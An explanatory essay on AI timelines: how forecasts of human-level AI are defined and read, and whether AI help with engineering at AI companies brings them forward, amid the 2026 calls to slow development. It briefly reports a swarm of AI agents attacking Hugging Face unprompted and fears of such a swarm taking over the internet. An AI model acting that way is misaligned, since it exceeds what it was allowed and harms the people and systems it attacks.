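# AI timelines and AI-assisted engineering: how to judge whether AI help in building AI brings human-level AI closer

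## AI timelines and what safety debates use them for

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. That level is often human-level AI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sometimes it is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, officials and AI companies use timelines to make practical decisions, such as which safety research to start and how soon to legislate.

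According to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies by mid-2026. Many forecasters take this as a sign that human-level AI is closer than they had thought, since AI now helps to build AI. Others answer that tools have saved programmers labour since the first compilers, and that nobody can work out from the labour saved when human-level AI will arrive. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what a timeline is, which is harder to define than the single year in a headline suggests.

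### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive. People usually report only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread over earlier and later dates.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put their median date for human-level AI at the end of 2034, eight years away. Ana thinks she knows roughly what remains to be done, and her forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years. Ben thinks that one missing idea stands in the way and that, as long as it is missing, somebody is equally likely to find it in any given year, so the chance that it is still missing halves every eight years. Arrival within three years is 2.5 standard deviations below Ana's mean, so she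 gives it a 0.6% chance. Ben gives it $1 - 2^{-3/8}$, or about 23%, so he has nearly forty times as much reason as Ana to care about work that produces results by 2029. He also puts 18% on a wait of more than twenty years, which Ana all but rules out, so neither of them simply has the "shorter timeline".

Timelines also come with conditions, which people tend to drop when they repeat them. A forecaster may mean the date "if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible", or if the supply of chips keeps growing, or if no government intervenes. Each condition excludes futures in which the milestone comes late, so the conditional date is earlier than the date the same person would give without it. This gap mattered less while no company was holding back. On 30 November 2026, though, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic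 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). That news is a reason to move a forecast of the actual date, if only slightly, but not a forecast that assumes full technical speed.

### From code to a date

The argument about AI-assisted engineering runs through several quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures difficulty, and a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish the task much faster than that. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, gave about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024 and 12 hours for one released two years later.
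- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Its main use here is to show pace, in points gained per year.
- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at their coding work. At 1x it has no effect.
- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's whole useful output, coding and everything else.
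- R&D speedup is the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as on labour.

The last three can differ widely. Suppose a researcher spends two days of a five-day week on code, and AI makes her five times as fast at coding but no faster at the rest of her work. She now finishes the old week's work in 3.4 days instead of five, so a coding uplift of 5x gives a researcher uplift of about 1.5x. If experiments were already waiting for time on her company's computers, the R&D speedup may be smaller still.

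The argument that AI-assisted engineering shortens timelines has five steps: AI writes code, so engineers work faster, so research output rises, so AI progress speeds up, so the milestone comes sooner. Each step after the first can fail even if the one before it holds. Favaro and Clark reported one such obstacle from inside Anthropic. As the company handled more code, human review became the new bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. They also described a surge of new ideas and projects, far more than the company could pursue.

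Public evidence is plentiful for the first link (Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude) but quickly becomes scarcer for the later ones. The fifth link is mostly arithmetic, but it rests on assumptions that people rarely state. If all the remaining work goes twice as fast from now on, an eight-year wait becomes a four-year one. Ana's chance of seeing the milestone by the end of 2029 then rises from 0.6% to 16%, and Ben's from 23% to 41%. This holds only if the speedup lasts and neither Ana nor Ben had already allowed for it. A forecaster who in 2024 expected AI to be doing this much engineering by 2026 has learned nothing new and has no reason to change the date.

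### What people decide by the date

A safety research programme that needs ten years is of little use to someone who expects human-level AI in five, but such research can also start too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intend) to doing human psychology on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 worth studying. The useful period for this research therefore begins when models are capable enough to show the problem and ends when they are too capable to experiment on safely, and a timeline is an estimate of how long that period will last.

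Regulation also takes time to put in place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Favaro and Clark made a similar point about arms control. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union verified the removal of whole classes of missile, but that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to build, and "we don't have that long." That claim assumes a short timeline, though it gives no year. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is thirty years off can reject it, along with much of the argument for acting quickly.

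The decision that depends most on when human-level AI will arrive is whether to slow AI development. Slowing down would delay medical benefits and might let a rival catch up, but it would also provide extra time, which is more valuable the sooner human-level AI would otherwise arrive. In 2026, people inside the AI companies argued for slowing down largely on the basis of engineering evidence.

### The calls of 2026 to slow development

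Favaro and Clark laid out the chain most fully, from the share of code that Claude writes, to the experiments it runs, to recursive self-improvement, which they defined as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," they wrote. They described three possible futures, in which the trend stalls, AI automates most of the work while people still choose the research directions, or AI takes over the whole process. They thought the first was unlikely and that the evidence pointed to the second. They answered the objection that choosing problems is the part that counts by arguing that AI advances mostly by small steps (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it), and that Claude now does this kind of work well. They concluded only that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and said Anthropic expected to use it if other leading developers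 verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one company alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

In late July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. In the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that the signers were asking for preparation, not for a slower pace now. He also thought the 1,224 signatures showed that many employees expected automated research to accelerate soon.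 The signatures do show this, but they don't show how good those employees are at forecasting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that week that no company could risk slowing down alone.

By September Amodei was asking for the slowdown itself. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly, he wrote, because AI was helping to build the next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen", whereas his colleagues in June had reserved the term for the finished state. His second reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that if slowing down gave developers "an extra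 year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with their rivals.

Amodei had asserted the fourth link of the chain, that AI progress had sped up, but outsiders could not check his claim. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published something close to a check. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed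 most of that acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed reasons for caution: the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, it falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that many people had nonetheless shortened their timelines because of the result, and recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

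On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and voluntarily committed Anthropic to 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticised the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between 12 and 18 months, about the extra year that Amodei had asked for in September, but six waits of 14 days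 would total only 84 days. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model can keep helping with research during each wait.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to keep China down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead. Amodei himself still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined, because that condition would remove an objection about China but not the objection that AI can be built safely.

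### The case against leaning on dates

Many people would rather plan without dates. They argue that AI forecasts have a poor record, so a sensible plan should work whether human-level AI comes in 2028 or 2045. Some plans already work without a date. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that other developers should also pause once notified. Anthropic has a similar early-warning threshold, based on how much AI speeds up AI research.

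A trigger is useful only if someone notices in time that it has been met. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. They published that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time of the time horizon at about four months, so nearly one doubling would have passed by then. Measurement is also getting harder, according to a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Safety teams also have limited budgets, and a team that must choose between a two-year project and a ten-year one is assuming a timeline, even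 if it never states one.

Another objection is that the speed of change after the milestone may matter more than the milestone's date. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, governments may have no time to react, even if the process starts in 2040. An early start is much less frightening if the change takes decades. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, focused on speed in his response to METR's findings. He wrote that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks grow, in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outside the laboratory, the speed of change also depends on adoption. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, but expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within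 five because adoption takes time.

This objection is right about what matters, but the date is still relevant. The same R&D speedup that would bring the milestone forward would also drive the changes after it, so evidence about when the milestone arrives is also evidence about how fast those changes will come. The date also determines how much preparation is in place when the rapid changes begin. Amodei's waiting period is an attempt to control the speed of change directly, whatever one's median estimate of the date.

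Companies that announce short timelines have a financial interest in them, because they sell the technology they are forecasting. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) reported a figure of 90% for the share of Anthropic's programming done by AI alongside Amodei's beliefs about the next year or two. The same article called the company's new tools the talk of Silicon Valley. On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest public offering of shares on record, raising $81 billion. Alberto noted that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of that offering.

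Companies have an interest in how large the speedup appears, but it does not always lead them to exaggerate. A company that admits to a large speedup invites regulation and may cross its own safety thresholds. In two cases, outsiders thought Anthropic was making too little of the acceleration. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Brinsa also reported that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR (2026) had already complained, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, that the company's argument about these risks overlooked a way in which AI research could accelerate substantially.

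How much to discount a claim therefore depends on who could check it. Amodei's two-year forecast is an opinion from an interested party. The acceleration that METR measured deserves more weight, though less than a fully open study would. METR accepts no payment for this work, but according to its *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. McCandlish said this was because publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

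## Choosing the milestone whose date is forecast

After METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, several well-known forecasters gave much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports three of their warnings, which give similar dates for different events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that in six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

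People use "human-level AI" to refer to very different milestones. The least demanding is an AI that a software company would rather keep than its programmers, and the most demanding is a set of machines that can do every job.

### The main definitions

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra, then his colleague, quantified this in 2020 as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Software could therefore meet Cotra's definition without causing the transition that Karnofsky's requires.

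AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about ability instead. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. For both milestones, respondents are to consider what is feasible, even if no one adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

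"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no agreed meaning, so forecasting organisations write their own tests, and the forecasting site Metaculus has two. Its "weakly general" AI is a single system that passes a text-only Turing test, works out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, does well on school-leavers' mathematics and learns an old Atari game from limited play. Under the rules of Metaculus's *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a credible statement by the developers can settle the question without a demonstration. Metaculus's "first general" AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test that uses images and sound as well as text, with judges who try to expose it as a machine. It also has to answer expert-level exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises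 this test as too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI that could do most remote jobs might fail it, and also as too loose, because an AI could pass without being able to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves physical work out of the definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

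Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI", which comes from an essay by Amodei. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The AI Futures Project's first milestones concern coding inside an AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer and is efficient enough that 5% of the company's computing budget can run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers. The definition does not require the AI to decide which experiments to run. The group later switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this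 as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company can reach that point while still employing all its engineers, as long as losing the AI would hurt it more than losing them.

One harder milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

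### The dates side by side

The Metaculus dates below come from the site's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Milestone | Who and when | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) | No catastrophe, slowdown or major supply disruption |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Not clearly stated |
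| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated; probability unclear |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| First general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
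| AGI, non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 | None |

The Automated Coder dates are the most outdated. In November the same group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with an Automated Coder arriving in 2028 or 2030.

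Some of the spread in dates comes from forecasting different milestones. Metaculus's forecasters put their two milestones about four years apart, and the same person can believe both dates. To see how much people disagree about what will happen, one has to compare their forecasts of the same milestone. In April 2025, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch was 2033. All of them were very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

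The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagree far more, although their milestones are nearly the same. Both concern non-physical work, and TED-AI looks harder to reach because it has to match top experts. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, for an overall chance of about 20% by 2039.

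Different definitions cannot explain that gap. Different conditions explain a little of it, because the AI Futures forecasters assume that nobody slows AI down, while the institute's question depends on a majority of its panel agreeing that AGI exists. Timing also matters, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. Most of what remains is disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the panel probably underestimated progress on one short-term question. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a Claude model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but a time horizon on software tasks is not enough to work out by how many years.

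### Every task and every occupation

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. But the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey forecast full automation 56 years after high-level machine intelligence.

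AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile one answer with the other. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so different beliefs about AI are unlikely to explain a gap of half a century, and the questions themselves must account for most of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, points to two differences besides the definitions. Only the participants asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and those asked about occupations first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. This is a guess, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

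People often call this a framing effect. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that psychologists seem to reserve that term for presenting the same information positively or negatively, so "wording effect" would be more accurate. The effect is large compared with the changes in forecasts that make the news. Over eight years of AI progress, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. That is about a third of the gap produced by the choice of question, which was 56 years in 2024. The gap has been shrinking, though, from more than a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

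Averaging the two dates would give 2070, which answers neither question. A forecaster using the survey has to decide which question is more relevant to their decision, and treat the answer as less precise than it looks. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each set and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The 2024 sample also has weaknesses. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

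### Which dates engineering evidence moves

The test for an Automated Coder covers only coding, so measuring how much AI speeds up engineers is directly relevant to forecasting its date. A milestone that covers all occupations would take further time after coding is automated.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 Carla expects an Automated Coder in four years and the automation of every occupation 16 years after that. She then sees convincing evidence that the Automated Coder is only two years away. Her date for it moves from 2030 to 2028, which halves the wait, while her date for all occupations moves from 2046 to 2044, which shortens the wait by a tenth. She had already allowed for automated coders helping with the later work when she chose 16 years, so the second date moves by more than two years only if the evidence also convinces her that these coders will help more than she had thought.

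Published revisions fit this pattern. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster progress in coding by AI agents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, a question closer to transformative AI. Its ten-level scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and they now give a 35% chance to level 9 or above. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the panel may be slower to change their minds than Kokotajlo and Lifland.

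### What could separate coding from everything else

Physical work is the most obvious gap. An AI can write code without a body, but a system that meets AI Impacts' definitions has to outperform plumbers and nurses. The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project leave physical work out of their milestones. Those milestones therefore require fewer advances, and their forecast dates should respond more to news about software.

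Judgement could also slow progress. Programs can often check code automatically, but they can't check in the same way whether an experiment is worth running. Some evidence suggests that AI is catching up here too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, a sense for which ideas will work. But the tasks tested had verifiable answers, and much real work doesn't. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that ordinary work is messier than the benchmarks. He writes that the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which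 publishes less of it, so his finding may not hold for the company where METR found the acceleration.

The forecasters disagree most about how long it will take to automate judgement once coding is automated. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI, because the automated researchers would build better systems themselves. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project more about that milestone than about what follows it.

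Adoption and regulation matter only for some definitions. A few managers can decide to rely on an AI coder, whereas changing the growth rate of the world economy takes decisions by millions of firms, hospitals and public offices. AI Impacts and Cotra deliberately leave adoption out of their tests, but Karnofsky's definition includes it. A law that stopped companies from selling their best models would delay AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition requires a commercial product. It would not delay an Automated Coder that a company uses internally. A speed limit on self-improvement, like the one Amodei proposed, would delay both.

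### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Anthropic's 2025 prediction is an example of a forecast that gives a date and a description but no test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, found three versions of it. In his essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its formal submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about that submission, the company cited the essay and wrote "we expect", which is a much stronger claim.

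Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, assumed a probability of about 50% for the prediction and proposed testing it by three abilities. Powerful AI would be able to run AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood's own estimate of the prediction's chance was 6%. METR's trend pointed to a later date, and Redwood thought one to four years might pass between the full automation of engineering and powerful AI, partly because the last few skills an AI lacks are often the hardest to train.

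Redwood also worked out that, if Anthropic were right, research engineers would be almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September, and AI would do all research engineering by December. Redwood itself expected engineers to be only 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year, and AI to have a time horizon of about three hours at 80% success. AI reached that horizon by May. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was already multiplying AI research labour as a whole by 1.7, which suggests a higher figure for engineering alone. Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding was 2x.

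So events in 2026 moved faster than Redwood had expected but, on these estimates, more slowly than Anthropic's prediction required. METR's November report changed the comparison again. Redwood had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by about that much. Either engineers there had gained far more than the August estimates suggested, or AI progress depends less on engineering speed than Redwood thought. Redwood's 6% now looks too low, but even if events had followed Anthropic's path through June, Redwood would have raised it only to about 15%.

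### How to read a stated timeline

Four questions catch most misreadings:

1. **Which milestone?** Look for the test, because the name is not enough. Even within one post, the Forecasting Research Institute words its AGI test in two ways, once with the 90th-percentile professional and once, in a footnote, with "the top human performance".
2. **Under which condition?** The institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the even-odds date is the one by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). Drawing a straight line between the published points of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 puts it at about 2057. The AI Futures Project made its own condition clear only in August 2026, when it announced that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.
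3. **Median, most likely year or range?** When the group published its scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his single most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some newspapers later compared such most-likely years with newer medians and so exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved, as a summary on Longterm Wiki notes. Averages are different again. A market on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus's criteria but shows an expected year of 2036, and a small chance of a very late date can pull an average well above the median.
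4. **When did the forecaster make it?** Find the date of the answers as well as the date of publication. The AI Impacts figures that appeared in September 2026 were already 21 months old. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update.

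## Judging whether AI help with engineering is evidence of an earlier date

Suppose a forecaster chooses the Automated Coder as her milestone, then learns that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether she should predict an earlier date depends on what she thinks this is evidence of. *When AI Builds AI* is a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, on a workshop it held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers see the use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

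News that AI is helping to build AI can affect the estimated date of human-level AI in three ways. The help may speed up further progress, it may show how much AI can already do, or it may show that progress is ahead of or behind an earlier forecast. People often switch between these in the middle of an argument, although each depends on its own assumptions.

### Help as a cause of faster progress

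The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) mentions the prediction alongside a claim that truly self-improving systems are close.

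Good assumed a machine that already beats people at everything, including design, and no AI of 2026 is known to do that. The modern argument starts with an AI that does only part of the work of AI research. This makes the research somewhat faster, so the next AI arrives somewhat sooner and does a larger part. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes this process as spread over many specialised tools, rather than as a single machine rewriting itself. Some of the help doesn't involve engineers' code. For example, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mentions AI that rates the outputs of other models during training.

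AI help brings a milestone forward in this way only if it eases whatever was holding research back and speeds research up more than the forecaster had already assumed. The size of the speedup is also easy to misjudge. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball starts from Amodei's estimate that a leading company makes its algorithms about four times as efficient each year, so that the same computing power yields a much better model. Ball considers that a large automated workforce might raise that figure to 4.8, or to 8. It might even reach 40 if gains grow in proportion to a tenfold increase in researchers, which he thinks unlikely.

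These numbers are closer together when converted into dates. If a milestone needs a 64-fold gain in efficiency, reaching it takes three years at 4x a year, about two years and eight months at 4.8x, two years at 8x, and a little over 13 months at 40x. Because yearly gains multiply, even Ball's extreme case shortens the wait by less than a factor of three.

### Help as a sign of what AI can do

AI help with engineering can be evidence that human-level AI will arrive earlier than previously expected, even if the help saves no time. If a company built an AI that could do everything its engineers do but never used it, research would go no faster. Anyone who learned about the AI would still have good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because one of the steps needed to reach it would be complete.

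Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a case of this kind in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking that the results make sense. He then looks at how good AI is at three skills that AI research depends on: replicating published results, combining machine-learning techniques to solve a technical problem, and optimising AI systems. If AI masters all three, most of the remaining work is choosing a direction.

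An AI that can do 80% of the tasks in a job may be close to doing the whole job, or it may still be far from it because the remaining tasks are the hardest. We can infer an early date from present ability only if the remaining tasks are similar enough to the ones AI can already do.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI help with engineering is evidence of an earlier date for human-level AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers. He thinks AI could soon make AI systems much faster and more efficient, since a program can measure both speed and efficiency. He expects no similar progress in creativity, which researchers don't know how to test.

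### Help as a check on an earlier forecast

News can also show that a forecast was too slow or too fast, but only if the forecaster wrote down a number beforehand and the forecast date depended on that number.

*AI 2027* is a scenario whose authors later reported that events had moved about 65% as fast as they had predicted. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the most important part of the forecast was how much AI would accelerate its own development, which the same authors estimated had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The 17% matters more for the date because the whole scenario depended on AI research speeding itself up, while the 65% describes progress in general.

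METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Greenblatt had expected at most 1.3x for the year, so he had reason to shorten his timeline. The same finding would be a reason for someone who had expected 3x to lengthen theirs.

A single surprise shouldn't count for much, since models vary. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did significantly better than he expected, but he didn't consider that much of an update by itself. He raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 still exceeded them.

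### The objection that these are ordinary tools

Some tools have helped to build their successors without being a reason to expect human-level AI within a few years. Compilers compile their own next versions, engineers design new chips with software that runs on the previous generation, and programmers who improve search engines use search engines to look up their problems.

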